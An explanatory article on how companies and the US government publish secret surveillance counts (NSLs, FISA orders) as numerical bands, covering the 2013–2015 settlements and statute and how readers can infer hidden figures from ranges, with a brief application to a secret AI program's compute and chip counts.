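# Reporting secret-program figures in numerical bands and ranges

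## What it means to publish a secret figure as a range

In March 2013 Google began including national security letters (NSLs), which are FBI demands for basic records about a company's customers, in its *Transparency Report*. A transparency report is a company's periodic publication of how many government demands for user data it received. Google gave the number of NSLs as a range, 0–999, for each year from 2009 to 2012. The company explained that the FBI, the Justice Department and other agencies had raised the concern that exact numbers "might reveal information about investigations".

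Google also gave ranges for the number of accounts affected by national security letters (NSLs). According to AFP's *Google says FBI watching the Web (Update)* (2013), the range was 1,000–1,999 in every year except 2010, when it was 2,000–2,999. These were probably the first figures on NSLs from any private company. The government usually forbids recipients to discuss the letters, and the law professor Matthew Waxman, in *Google's Transparency Report on NSLs*, inferred that Google and the government had reached an agreement.

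The ranges were crude but still informative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2013), a digital rights group that was challenging the letters in court, wrote that the figures eased fears of sweeping access to user accounts, at least at Google, because the letters had never covered more than 3,000 accounts in a year. Readers could also work out that the average letter in 2010 covered more than two accounts, since at most 999 letters covered at least 2,000 accounts. But they could not tell whether Google had received 40 letters in 2012 or 940, or whether the number was rising or falling.

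### The demands and the secrecy around them

Google explains in its privacy policy that a national security letter (NSL) needs no judge's approval and covers only limited subscriber information. The FBI can use one to get a subscriber's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records from the company, but not Gmail messages, search queries, YouTube videos or IP addresses.

To get more than that, the government can use a FISA order, which is a demand made under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), usually with the approval of a special court of eleven federal judges. The term here includes directives, which the government sends to companies under one part of the Act. Some FISA orders cover content, which is what people write or store, such as e-mail text, documents, photos, and videos. Others cover only non-content, which is the records around a communication,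 such as the "from" and "to" fields of an e-mail or the IP addresses associated with an account.

Each demand targets one or more selectors, which are identifiers such as account names or e-mail addresses. The number of demands is therefore a separate figure from the number of selectors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes national totals every April and explains this distinction each time. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the example of a national security letter that lists three e-mail addresses, which counts as one letter and three requests for information. Neither figure is a count of people, since one person may have several accounts.

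The law keeps such numbers from the public in two ways. A nondisclosure requirement, or gag order, forbids the recipient of a demand to talk about it. Through classification, the government formally marks information as secret. *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order by President Obama, lets an official classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe that damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to expected damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

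The information must also fall into a listed category. The list includes intelligence activities and the capabilities of systems and projects that relate to national security. These categories are broad enough to cover a count of wiretap orders or of the computers in a secret laboratory. The order bars officials from classifying anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but it lets them classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. That rule matters for ranges because a publisher who releases one every six months is gradually assembling a compilation.

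The government often publishes exact national totals. ODNI reports that the FBI issued 8,865 NSLs in 2025. For the same year, it reports one FISA order, with one target, for a pen register or similar device, which captures the numbers that a phone calls or receives calls from. Google publishes only a range for the NSLs it receives. Its count concerns its own users, while a national total doesn't identify any company. Readers can still combine the two. Google reported receiving 500–999 NSLs in each half of 2023, and the FBI issued 11,158 that year, so roughly 9 to 18 percent of them went to Google.

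The government also reports some of its own totals as ranges. In an April 2026 letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) said it had filed 254 final applications in 2025 for electronic surveillance or physical searches under FISA. But it gave ranges for the number of people it had targeted for electronic surveillance ("between 500 and 999") and the number of those who were US persons, roughly citizens and permanent residents ("between zero and 499").

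### Bands, rounding and ceilings

The intervals in these examples are bands. A band is a fixed numerical interval, such as 0–499, that a publisher prints in place of the exact figure inside it. The publisher sets the edges before it knows the count, so their placement reveals nothing about the count. If it drew a new interval around the true figure each time, say 290–390 for a count of 340, readers would soon learn to take the midpoint as the count.

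Band width is the distance from the bottom of a band to the top. The band 0–499 holds 500 possible counts and is usually called a band of 500. An order-of-magnitude band has a top ten times its bottom, such as 100 to 1,000.

Here is a count of 340 in each form:

| Form | What the publisher prints | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 340 | 340 |
| Band of 500 | 0–499 | from 0 to 499 |
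| Band of 100 | 300–399 | from 300 to 399 |
| Order-of-magnitude band | 100 to 1,000 | from 100 to 1,000 |
| Rounding to the nearest hundred | 300 | from 250 to 349 |
| Ceiling | no more than 400 | from 0 to 400 |

Rounding replaces the figure with a nearby round number. This hides about as much as a band of the same width, but a reader who does not know the rounding rule may take the result for an exact count. The two methods are sometimes confused. EFF described Google's 2013 numbers as "rounded to the nearest thousand", but Google had published bands. Rounding would have turned 340 letters into 0 and 640 into 1,000, while both counts fall in the band 0–999.

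A ceiling is a published upper limit with no lower limit. The U.S. Code requires one when ODNI estimates how many phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers appeared in the data from certain FISA orders. If the estimate is below 500, ODNI must write "fewer than 500" instead of the number. Since a count cannot be negative, this is equivalent to the band 0–499. A ceiling can be less informative than a band if the publisher sets it high. For example, a publisher could truthfully report 340 as "no more than 5,000", and a reader could not tell how far the actual figure was below the ceiling.

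### The four choices in any scheme

Anyone who designs a scheme for reporting secret figures in bands has to decide how wide the bands are, whether the lowest one includes zero, which categories to add together, and how long to wait before publishing.

Bands of the same width can hide almost everything about one figure and almost nothing about another. For the second half of 2023, Google reported 0–499 FISA requests for content, affecting 118,000–118,499 accounts. Both bands are 500 wide, but the second gives the number of accounts to within half a percent, while the number of requests could be 5 or 450. Order-of-magnitude bands leave an uncertainty of a factor of ten at every scale, so they suit quantities that range from very small to very large. Width also determines which changes are visible. With bands of 1,000, a company could go from receiving 20 letters a year to 900 and report the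 same range both times. Narrower bands would reveal that growth to the public and to anyone under investigation.

When the lowest band starts at zero, a publisher reporting in that band does not confirm that it received any demands. This hardly matters for Google, because people already assume that the FBI sends it demands. For an e-mail service with a few thousand users, it may matter more than the width of the band. A suspect using that service could learn from an entry of 1–499 that the FBI had taken an interest in somebody there, but could not learn this from an entry of 0–499. Starting at zero also means that readers cannot distinguish a company with no demands from one with hundreds. Some bands do start higher. Google's current table has an entry of 11–499 NSLs for the second half of 2021, which rules out any number from zero to ten.

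Readers also need to know which kinds of demands a range counts. Google's 2013 figures covered only NSLs, but this was not clear at the time. When EFF asked whether the numbers included secret orders from the FISA court, Google gave a vague answer. In June 2013, after news reports that the National Security Agency was collecting data from Google and other large companies, Google confirmed that the figures excluded those orders, so 0–999 was not the range for all secret demands combined.

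Merging categories hides the size of each one. Reporting them separately is more informative, but it can allow differencing, which means recovering a hidden figure by subtracting one published figure from another. In the official NSL statistics for 2025, the Department of Justice divides the FBI's requests into three groups: 7,519 about US persons, 14,004 about other people, and 7,680 that sought only subscriber information. These add up to 29,203, the national total that ODNI publishes separately. If the department had withheld the third number, anyone with both documents could have found it by subtracting the other two from the total.

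Delaying publication makes a figure less useful to somebody who wants to know what investigators are doing this month, but the figure remains useful to the public, at least for studying trends. Google published its 2012 numbers about two months after the year ended. A longer delay protects more, though an old figure may still describe the activity fairly well if that activity lasts for years.

A reporting rule can allow narrower bands in exchange for less detail about the types of order or a longer delay. The current US statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a company use bands as narrow as 100, but only if it combines all its national security letters and FISA orders into one total and waits a year before reporting.

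### The same device for an AI program

All of this applies beyond surveillance. A government that ran a secret AI program would also hold numbers that outsiders wanted and it preferred to keep secret. The three that come up most often are training compute, chip count and capability tier. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The chip count is the number of AI processors a program holds, which analysts often convert into equivalents of one reference chip. A capability tier is a named level on an ordered scale of what an AI system can do, which an evaluator assigns by tests or by judgment.

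Compute figures run to 26 digits or more, so a band of 500 would be far too narrow, and an order-of-magnitude band, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, is the natural choice. Chip counts could use either kind of band. A capability tier already works like a band, since systems of somewhat different ability share one label, but its edges depend on the choice of tests, which may also be secret. The American Bazaar reported that a US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding when a system counts as a "covered frontier model".

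A published range works well, for surveillance counts and AI programs alike, when the public learns something useful from it and an adversary learns little new. Google's first ranges did fairly well by that standard. A citizen worried about mass collection through NSLs could see that the letters reached a few thousand accounts a year, not millions. A suspect with a Gmail account could see the same range but got almost no clue to whether the FBI had asked about that account. How much a range reveals depends on what each side already knew. If a foreign intelligence service can already estimate a program's chip count to within a factor of three, from purchase records or satellite photographs of its buildings, an order-of-magnitude band will probably add little, though it could be the first official figure the public has seen. If the service did not know the program existed, even the widest band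 would reveal that it did.

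## The 2014 settlement and the USA FREEDOM Act rules

The ranges that Google published in March 2013 covered only NSLs. Three months later, newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). Some reports described a program called PRISM and alleged that it let the agency tap directly into the servers of Apple, Google and other companies. The companies denied this, but they could not say how many FISA orders they received, or even whether they received any, so they could not support the denial with figures. Within days they asked the government to let them publish some.

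### The offer of June 2013

In response, the government let each company publish the total number of demands for customer data it received from federal, state and local authorities, in a band of 1,000. This total combined FISA orders and NSLs with ordinary criminal demands. A company could also publish the number of accounts affected, again in a band of 1,000, but it could not say what share of either total concerned national security.

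Facebook and Microsoft accepted the government's terms on 14 June 2013. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, called them "progress" in *Facebook Releases Data, Including All National Security Requests* (2013), because the government had never before let a company include FISA orders in a published figure. Microsoft released its range the same day, and Apple (2013) followed on 16 June.

| Company | Period | Demands of all kinds | Accounts affected |
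|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | July to December 2012 | 9,000–10,000 | 18,000–19,000 |
| Microsoft | July to December 2012 | 6,000–7,000 | 31,000–32,000 |
| Apple | December 2012 to May 2013 | 4,000–5,000 | 9,000–10,000 (accounts or devices) |

These figures were mainly useful as upper limits. Facebook had 1.1 billion monthly users, so even if every demand had concerned national security, together they would have reached fewer than two accounts in 100,000. Facebook wanted to show how small that share was, and Ullyot hoped the numbers would end "hyperbolic and false assertions" in the press. Apple had a similar aim, and added that its most common requests came from police investigating robberies, looking for missing children or trying to find a patient with Alzheimer's disease. But the figures revealed almost nothing about how much national security surveillance there was. Facebook's range,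 for example, was consistent with anything from zero to more than 9,000 national security demands.

Microsoft accepted the offer but criticized it in the same statement, which listed the conditions. The company could publish figures for only one six-month period, in bands of 1,000, with all its consumer services combined and national security orders included only in a total with other agencies' demands. Microsoft wrote that what it could publish "continues to fall short" of what people needed to debate the issue. It had already published the number of criminal demands it received in all of 2012, so readers could at least try subtracting one figure from the other.

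Google turned the offer down because it already published its criminal demands separately from its NSLs and would have had to merge them. *The Christian Science Monitor* reported in *Facebook, Microsoft allowed to reveal more about government data requests* that Google called lumping the two together "a step back for users" and asked to publish a separate total for national security requests, including FISA orders. That summer the government also let companies give exact criminal figures and report NSLs in bands of 1,000, as Google was doing, so long as they published nothing about FISA. Companies therefore had to choose between more detailed figures and a combined total that included FISA orders, and those that mainly wanted to rebut the PRISM stories had good reason to choose the combined total.

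The offer was also legally weak. Apple had asked to report each type of national security demand separately. The FBI refused by telephone on 15 June and put its terms in a letter two days later, which Apple (2013) attached to a court brief that November. The FBI's general counsel, Andrew Weissmann, wrote that the bureau did "not intend to seek enforcement" of the gag orders if Apple kept to six-month totals in bands of 1,000, "starting at zero". He described this as an exercise of discretion, which set no precedent for other companies and which the FBI could reverse. He added in a footnote that the bureau could not cancel a court order or bind state and local authorities. He also warned that the FBI might reassess the risk of Apple's figures if more companies published theirs, the same concern about compilations that the classification rules describe.

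By November Apple had made its range more informative within these terms. It separated out requests about devices, such as lost or stolen phones, because those never involve national security, and published their exact number, which was 3,542 from US authorities in the first half of 2013. That left 1,000–2,000 requests about customer accounts. The maximum possible number of national security demands in half a year therefore fell from 5,000 to 2,000, although the two figures covered periods a month apart and the bands were as wide as before. Apple was still dissatisfied and told the court that the merging of categories was "a deliberate attempt to reduce public knowledge".

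### Five companies go to court

Google had gone to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves FISA orders, almost as soon as it turned down the offer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to the Court's Order* (2013) dates the motion to 18 June. Google asked for a declaratory judgment (a ruling on what the law permits) that it had a First Amendment right to publish "limited, aggregate statistics" about any FISA orders it received. Microsoft filed a similar motion on 19 June.

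Both companies then negotiated with the government through July and August. Mackie (2013) reported in *Microsoft, Google and Others Petition To Disclose Spy Request Details* that the talks failed. On 9 September, Google and Microsoft filed amended motions, and Yahoo and Facebook filed their own. LinkedIn followed on 17 September, according to the court. LinkedIn (2013) wanted to publish a figure for each provision of FISA, which is more detail than any later scheme has allowed. The court handled the five cases together, and Dropbox and Apple filed supporting briefs.

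The government filed its opposition on 30 September, arguing that the figures would show terrorist groups where US agencies were concentrating their efforts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. According to Apple's brief, the FBI had never said in June that the numbers were classified, but the Justice Department now told the court that all of them were. On 12 November the five companies asked the court to strike a response that the government had filed *ex parte*, which the judges could read but the companies could not.

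The cases closed on 27 January 2014 without a ruling on whether the companies had the right they claimed. According to the government's letter of that day, the companies and the deputy attorney general had been in discussions for a month. The parties agreed to dismiss the suits without prejudice, so any of the five companies could sue again. Later companies had no ruling from these cases to cite, and Twitter had to file its own lawsuit when it wanted to publish more.

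### The letter of 27 January 2014

The terms of what is usually called the settlement are in a four-page letter from Deputy Attorney General James Cole of the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) to the general counsels of Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo. Cole linked the new terms to a speech President Obama had given ten days earlier. Companies could choose between two ways of reporting, and under both they could publish the criminal demands they received without restriction. This met Google's main objection to the 2013 offer.

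Option One kept the categories apart. A company could publish six figures, each in a band of 1,000 starting with 0–999:

- the number of NSLs, and the number of customer accounts they affected
- the number of FISA orders for content, and the number of selectors they targeted
- the number of FISA orders for non-content, and the number of selectors they targeted

Under Option Two, a company could publish one total for all NSLs and FISA orders combined and another for all the selectors they targeted, in bands of 250 starting with 0–249. These bands were a quarter as wide as Option One's, but the company could not report FBI letters requesting a customer's name separately from court orders for the contents of a mailbox.

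Under Option One, companies could publish every six months, but their FISA figures had to be at least six months old. In Cole's example, a report published on 1 July 2015 would cover FISA orders up to 31 December 2014. This delay did not apply to NSL figures.

Under the second delay, a company had to leave what Cole called a "New Capability Order" out of its figures for two years. This was the first FISA order the company received for a particular platform, product or service, if the government designated it as one whose disclosure would reveal that the government was now collecting data from that service. An order received in the second half of 2014 would first appear in a report of 1 January 2017. Once the company had published the order, later orders of the same type had only the six-month delay. The two-year delay did not apply to an upgrade to an existing public service if the company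 had already disclosed orders of the same type for that service.

This delay probably matters more for counts of selectors than for counts of orders. One extra order would almost never move a company out of the band 0–999, but a single order can target many selectors. A jump from 0–999 to 3,000–3,999 selectors soon after a company launched a messaging app would strongly suggest that the app was under surveillance. Cole let companies add a general note that their reports "may or may not" include orders subject to the delay, provided that they did not say whether they had received any.

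Cole left open how to report any continued bulk collection of telephone records, writing in a footnote that the best method would depend on how the government restructured the program. In 2013 the NSA was still collecting these records in bulk, and a single order to Verizon had covered all of its customers' call records, every day, for three months. A count of orders is nearly meaningless for such a program, since the number could be one.

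Companies had a firmer legal basis for publishing the figures than in 2013, when the FBI had only promised not to enforce a gag. On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Notice* (2014) that the Director of National Intelligence had declassified the figures, so far as they were reported in the form the letter allowed. The department added that the letter also set the limits for "similarly situated companies", which had taken no part in the talks. A week later, in *Facebook Releases New Data About National Security Requests*, Stretch (2014) welcomed the "important new information" that Facebook could now give its users.

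### Section 1874

Congress was already working on a law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters* describes four bills from 2013 and 2014 that would have let recipients report publicly on the NSLs they received. One of them, an early version of the USA FREEDOM Act, passed the House in May 2014 by 303 votes to 121 but did not become law. A new version became law on 2 June 2015 as the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*. Its section 603 is now section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

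Under section 1874, *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2018), a company may report in one of four ways:

| Band width | Separate figures | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | NSLs, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders, with the selectors for each; non-content selectors split further by legal authority | Half a year | None for NSLs; 180 days for FISA orders; 540 days for a first order on a new service |
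| 500 | The same, without the further split | Half a year | The same |
| 250 | One total for all demands and one for all selectors | Half a year | None |
| 100 | One total for all demands and one for all selectors | One year | One year |

The House Judiciary Committee explained the provision only briefly in its report on the bill, *Uniting and Strengthening America by Fulfilling Rights and Ensuring Effective Discipline* (2015). It had modeled the provision on the January 2014 settlement and meant "to capture reporting by companies as it was agreed to" there. The bands of 1,000 and 250 come from Cole's letter. The bands of 500 and 100 are new, and the committee did not explain why it chose those widths, or why bands of 100 were safe after a year but bands of 50 were not. The report gives no calculation behind the numbers, which look like the product of bargaining.

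Cole's letter had used "accounts affected" for NSLs and "selectors targeted" for FISA orders, while the statute uses "customer selectors targeted" for both. The committee wanted the phrase to cover cases where one identifier from the government matches several accounts, or the reverse, and in these cases the company may report the number of accounts it returned. For example, if the FBI sends one phone number and the company finds three accounts registered to it, the company can report three. Two companies that received identical demands could therefore publish different selector figures and both be following the law, though their figures will often fall in the same band.

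#### What narrowed and what did not

For a company that wants to keep its categories separate, the bands narrowed from 1,000 to 500 between 2014 and 2015. The statute still offers bands of 1,000, but their only advantage is that the company can further split its non-content selectors among three authorities: pen registers, ordinary demands for business records, and continuing demands for call records. Congress created the last of these in the same Act to replace the bulk telephone program, so the split may have been a late answer to the question in Cole's footnote. It would have interested phone companies and their customers most.

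To report in bands of 250, a company has to combine all its figures into a single total. It can also report sooner, because the 180-day delay on FISA figures does not apply, probably because the total does not reveal whether it includes a FISA order. A company that receives an order in June can include it in a total published in July. To narrow the bands from 250 to 100, the company has to report once a year instead of twice and wait another year before publishing.

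The annual report is about five times as precise as two half-yearly reports combined. It gives the yearly total within a band of 100, while two half-yearly bands of 0–249 add up to a total anywhere from 0 to 498. But its figures come out between one and two years after the demands they cover.

No structure allows a company to combine narrow bands, separate categories and recent FISA figures. None allows it to publish an exact count, which the five companies had asked the court to permit.

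The USA FREEDOM Act shortened the delay for new services but applied it to more orders. The delay fell from two years to 540 days, or about 18 months, and now runs from the day the order arrives. An order that arrived on 1 July 2014 would have stayed out of the figures until January 2017 under Cole's letter, but only until late December 2015 under the statute's rule. The letter's delay applied only when the government designated an order as revealing a new capability. The statute's delay covers every first order on a service, even a service that everybody already assumes the government can search, unless the service is only an upgrade of an existing public one.

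#### The lowest band includes zero

The lowest band begins at zero for every category in every structure. This goes back to the FBI's terms of June 2013, under which Microsoft could say that its total included any FISA orders it had received, but could not confirm that it had received any.

This protection has a gap, because a company that has never received a demand has no gag to obey and can say so. Apple made this argument in its brief, and wrote in its November 2013 report that it had "never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act", the provision behind the bulk telephone program. Microsoft had made a similar statement in June about orders like the one to Verizon. If companies with nothing to report say "none", readers will suspect that any company that prints 0–499 has received something. The band hides whether a company has received a demand only if some companies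 print it when their true figure is zero.

The statute leaves room for other kinds of figures in two ways. Subsection (c) lets a company publish in a different "time, form, or manner", on better terms than the four structures offer, if the government agrees. The section also covers only demands that come with a nondisclosure requirement, so a company may be able to count a letter openly once its gag ends. Either route could explain an entry like Google's 11–499 for NSLs, which is not one of the statutory bands.

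### Changes since 2015

Congress has amended section 1874 once, in January 2018, to add a missing comma and correct the phrase "comply in the into". The band widths, categories and delays stayed the same. An online copy of the U.S. Code that its publisher last updated on 30 March 2026 has identical text and lists no amendments, but it includes new laws only up to late 2020. Google's figures for 2023 are still in bands of 500, which also suggests that the rules have not changed.

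The larger law around the reporting bands is less settled, though the dispute is about warrants rather than the bands. Section 702 of FISA lets the government direct companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, and it needs periodic renewal. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) described how a group of lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement in April 2026, and Congress extended the section by only ten days. The section expired in June. On 20 November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms.

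Section 1874 is in a different part of FISA from Section 702 and did not lapse. Directives continue for now because existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not renewed Section 702 by then, companies' figures for content orders will probably fall. Because of the 180-day delay, most companies' reports would not begin to show the drop until around the start of 2028.

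### One firm under all four structures

A hypothetical firm illustrates the reporting choices. In each half of 2025, it receives 40 NSLs targeting 60 selectors, 12 FISA content orders targeting 1,310 selectors, and no non-content orders. No selector appears twice, so the totals are 52 demands on 1,370 selectors in each half-year and 104 demands on 2,740 selectors for the year.

| Figure | True count | Bands of 1,000 | Bands of 500 | Bands of 250 | Bands of 100 (annual) |
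|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSLs | 40 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| NSL selectors | 60 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Content orders | 12 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Content selectors | 1,310 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,000–1,499 | | |
| Non-content orders | 0 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Non-content selectors | 0 | 0–999 for each authority | 0–499 | | |
| All demands | 52 (104 a year) | | | 0–249 | 100–199 |
| All selectors | 1,370 (2,740 a year) | | | 1,250–1,499 | 2,700–2,799 |

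Three of the four structures give the number of demands in a band that includes zero. The annual report is the only one in which the count itself shows that the firm received any, partly because its bands are narrower and partly because it covers a full year, in which the firm received twice as many demands as in half a year. If the firm had received 52 demands in the whole year, the annual report would also have read 0–99.

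The selector rows reveal in any case that the firm received at least one demand, because nobody can target 1,000 selectors without sending one. The wider bands also reveal more here about the kind of surveillance than the narrower ones do. With bands of 1,000 or 500, a reader learns that the demand was a FISA order for content, because the firm lists those selectors separately, whereas with bands of 250 the reader learns only that some demand arrived, which could have been an NSL.

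Without the content orders, the firm's reports would reveal much less. It would have 40 NSLs on 60 selectors in each half-year, so every figure in its half-yearly reports would fall in the lowest band. The annual report would give 0–99 demands on 100–199 selectors, and the second figure would be the only sign that the FBI had sent the firm anything.

The choice also determines when readers find out. For the second half of 2025, the firm could publish its combined total in bands of 250 at the start of January 2026, along with its NSL figures if it preferred bands of 500. The FISA figures in bands of 500 would have to wait until 29 June 2026. The annual report would not come out until 31 December 2026. (The law counts in periods of 180 days, slightly less than half a year, and the House committee expected companies to need some extra time.)

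Suppose one of the 12 content orders in the second half of 2025 was the first for a new messaging app, arrived on 1 October, and targeted 400 of the 1,310 selectors. If the firm reports in bands of 500, it must leave that order out until 25 March 2027. Its June 2026 report would therefore count only the other 910 selectors and give the band 500–999. A reader who took that band to cover all the content selectors targeted in that half-year would undercount them by at least 311. If the firm used bands of 250 instead, it would count the order at once and report 1,250–1,499 in January 2026.

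## How much a range gives away

The wider a band is compared with the figure inside it, the less it reveals. If the hypothetical firm reports in bands of 1,000, its 12 content orders appear as 0–999, which tells the reader almost nothing, and its 1,310 selectors appear as 1,000–1,999, which gives the number to within a factor of two. How much a band reveals also depends on what the reader already knew and what else the publisher has printed.

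### Fixed widths and orders of magnitude

If a band has width w and the true figure is N, the relative uncertainty is about w/N. A band 1,000 wide around a figure of 30,000 leaves an uncertainty of about 3 percent, and a reader who guesses the middle of the band will be off by at most half that. Around a figure of 340, the same band leaves an uncertainty of nearly 300 percent.

An order-of-magnitude band is equally precise at every scale, because its top is always ten times its bottom. If the bottom is L, the safest single guess is the geometric midpoint, L × √10, or about 3.2L, which is at most 3.2 times too high or too low. The ordinary midpoint, 5.5L, is riskier because it could be 5.5 times too high.

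| True figure | Band of 1,000 | Width ÷ figure | Order-of-magnitude band | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0–999 | 8,300% | 10 to 100 | 32 |
| 340 | 0–999 | 290% | 100 to 1,000 | 316 |
| 1,310 | 1,000–1,999 | 76% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,162 |
| 30,400 | 30,000–30,999 | 3.3% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 31,623 |
| 3,040,000 | 3,040,000–3,040,999 | 0.03% | 1 million to 10 million | 3.16 million |

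An order-of-magnitude band is more informative than a fixed-width band for figures below 100. Above 1,000 the fixed-width band is more informative, and its advantage grows with the figure. A publisher can also choose a ratio other than ten. If the top of each band is r times the bottom, the geometric midpoint is wrong by at most a factor of √r, which is about 1.4 for bands that double each time.

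On a scale where each band starts at a tenth of the one above it, no band includes zero. A publisher that wants to hide whether it has anything to report must therefore add a bottom band that does, such as 0–10.

### What the reader already knew

The width of a band is only an upper limit on what a reader still doesn't know. Readers combine the band with whatever they believed before, and the result can be much narrower than the band itself. Suppose that a company reports 16,000–16,999 targeted accounts, and that three readers had different ideas about the number beforehand:

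| Range before | Range after | Possible figures left |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19,999 | 16,000–16,999 | 1,000 of 20,000 |
| 10,000–16,099 | 16,000–16,099 | 100 of 6,100 |
| 16,200–16,799 | 16,200–16,799 | 600 of 600 |

A reader who had no idea of the number learns only the published band, and one who already had good information learns nothing. The reader who gains the most is one whose earlier estimate only just overlapped the band. That reader now knows the number to within 100, even though the company chose a width of 1,000. A publisher can't prevent this by choosing the width carefully, because it doesn't know what its adversaries believe.

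The same reasoning applies to whether a company has received any demands at all. Suppose half of all small e-mail services have received one, and each of these prints 0–499. If every service with nothing to report also prints 0–499, the chance that a service printing that range has received a demand is still 50 percent. But if four in five of the services with nothing to report print "none" instead, that chance rises to 83 percent (0.5 divided by 0.6).

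In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) argue for "leave-one-out" reasoning, under which a publication violates someone's confidentiality only if it lets an attacker infer something that the attacker could not have inferred had that person's record been left out. Their example is Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of residents identified as White in 2020. Anyone can guess a particular resident's race with 96.7 percent confidence, but the guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form, so the census has not violated her confidentiality. The matching test for a secret program is to compare what an adversary can infer with and without the published range.

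### Sums, differences and totals that must add up

When a reader adds bands together, their widths add too, so twelve half-yearly entries of 0–499 give a range about 6,000 wide. That range covers the worst case, but if the reader adds the midpoints instead, their errors usually cancel in part. If the true counts are spread evenly within their bands, the total of the twelve midpoints will be within about 1,000 of the true total 95% of the time. This doesn't work for a company whose counts are always near the bottom of the lowest band, because every midpoint is then too high.

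When a reader subtracts one range from another, the widths of the two ranges also add. Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report* gives 14,000–14,499 accounts affected by FISA content orders in the first half of 2019 and 14,500–14,999 in the second half, so the increase could be anywhere from 1 to 999 accounts. The range rose from 15,500–15,999 in the first half of 2021 to 21,000–21,499 in the second half, an increase of between 5,001 and 5,999. Bands of 500 therefore obscure the size of small changes almost completely but have little effect on large ones.

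Subtraction reveals more when a publisher prints both the parts and the total. Suppose a program's three sites each report 0–499 staff, and the published total is 1,400–1,499. Any two sites can have at most 998 staff together, so the third must have at least 402. The total has cut the possible values for each site from 500 to 98. A total of 700–799 would not have ruled out any value for a single site, so a publishing rule that protects the site figures one year may expose them the next.

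A reader with inside knowledge needs even less information. In an example by Nathan Goldschlag, a county has two breweries and the government publishes their combined employment. The owner of one brewery can subtract its own staff from the total to learn how many people the other employs. A contractor that supplied part of a secret program could do the same with a published total.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, extends the example to show that merging categories may not help. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing a figure for any single company, the statistical agency publishes one total for each town and one for each industry. Readers can't work out the individual figures from these four totals alone. But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are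 the only two publicly owned companies, so if the agency also publishes a total for publicly owned companies, readers can calculate every company's figure.

In an invented example, the totals are 17 employees for North Bend, 14 for bottling and 21 for the publicly owned pair. Adding the North Bend and public totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of the two bottlers once. Subtracting the bottling total leaves twice the brewery's staff (17 + 21 − 14 = 24), so the brewery has 12 employees. A reader can therefore work out one company's exact figure even though every published total covers two companies.

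Bands weaken this attack but don't stop it. Suppose the agency replaces all five totals with bands of ten, such as 10–19 for North Bend, and the remaining totals are 29 for South Bend and 32 for brewing. A reader who does the same sums and assumes that every company has at least one employee can still narrow the North Bend brewery's figure to between 11 and 18.

### Boundaries and overlapping grids

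A band reveals the most when a figure moves out of it. Suppose readers know that a count never changes by more than 20 from one report to the next. While the company prints 0–499, the count could be almost anywhere in that band. When the entry changes to 500–999, readers know that the count is now between 500 and 519 and that it was between 480 and 499 in the previous report. A figure that changes slowly, or that can only rise, is therefore easier to work out than one that fluctuates widely.

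Publishing the same figure in two sets of bands can reveal more than either band alone, unless every edge in the wider set is also an edge in the narrower one. A count of 2,740 falls in 2,700–2,799 in bands of 100 and in 2,500–2,749 in bands of 250, so a reader who sees both knows that it lies between 2,700 and 2,749. Of the four widths in the US statute, 250, 500 and 1,000 fit inside one another, but bands of 100 don't fit inside bands of 250. The statute mostly avoids the problem by using bands of 100 for full-year figures and bands of 250 for half-year figures.

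Even that leaves some overlap, as Microsoft's reports on NSLs show. Redmond Channel Partner (2013) reported that the company had given a range of 1,000–1,999 identifiers for the whole of 2012. Microsoft later gave 1,000–1,999 accounts for the first half of that year and 0–999 for the second. On their own, the half-yearly bands allow a total of up to 2,998, but the annual band caps it at 1,999. If both sets cover the same services and no account appears in both halves, the cap rules out about half of the million possible combinations of half-yearly figures. The cap doesn't narrow either half-year's range by itself, but anyone who learned from another source that the first-half figure was 1,800 would know that the second was below 200.

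### The Microsoft subtraction

Microsoft's figures provide a better test, because the company later published a range that shows how well the subtraction worked. Microsoft's *Law Enforcement Requests Report* listed 24,565 accounts that US authorities specified in criminal requests during 2012. In June 2013 the company announced that criminal and national security demands together had affected between 31,000 and 32,000 accounts in the second half of 2012 alone. This half-year total was higher than the full-year criminal figure, so national security demands must have accounted for at least some of the difference.

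Reuters noticed this at the time. Engadget's *Microsoft releases government data request stats* (2013) reports that Reuters halved the annual criminal figure and estimated that national security requests had affected most of the accounts in the new total. Half of 24,565 is about 12,300, which leaves between 18,700 and 19,700 accounts for national security.

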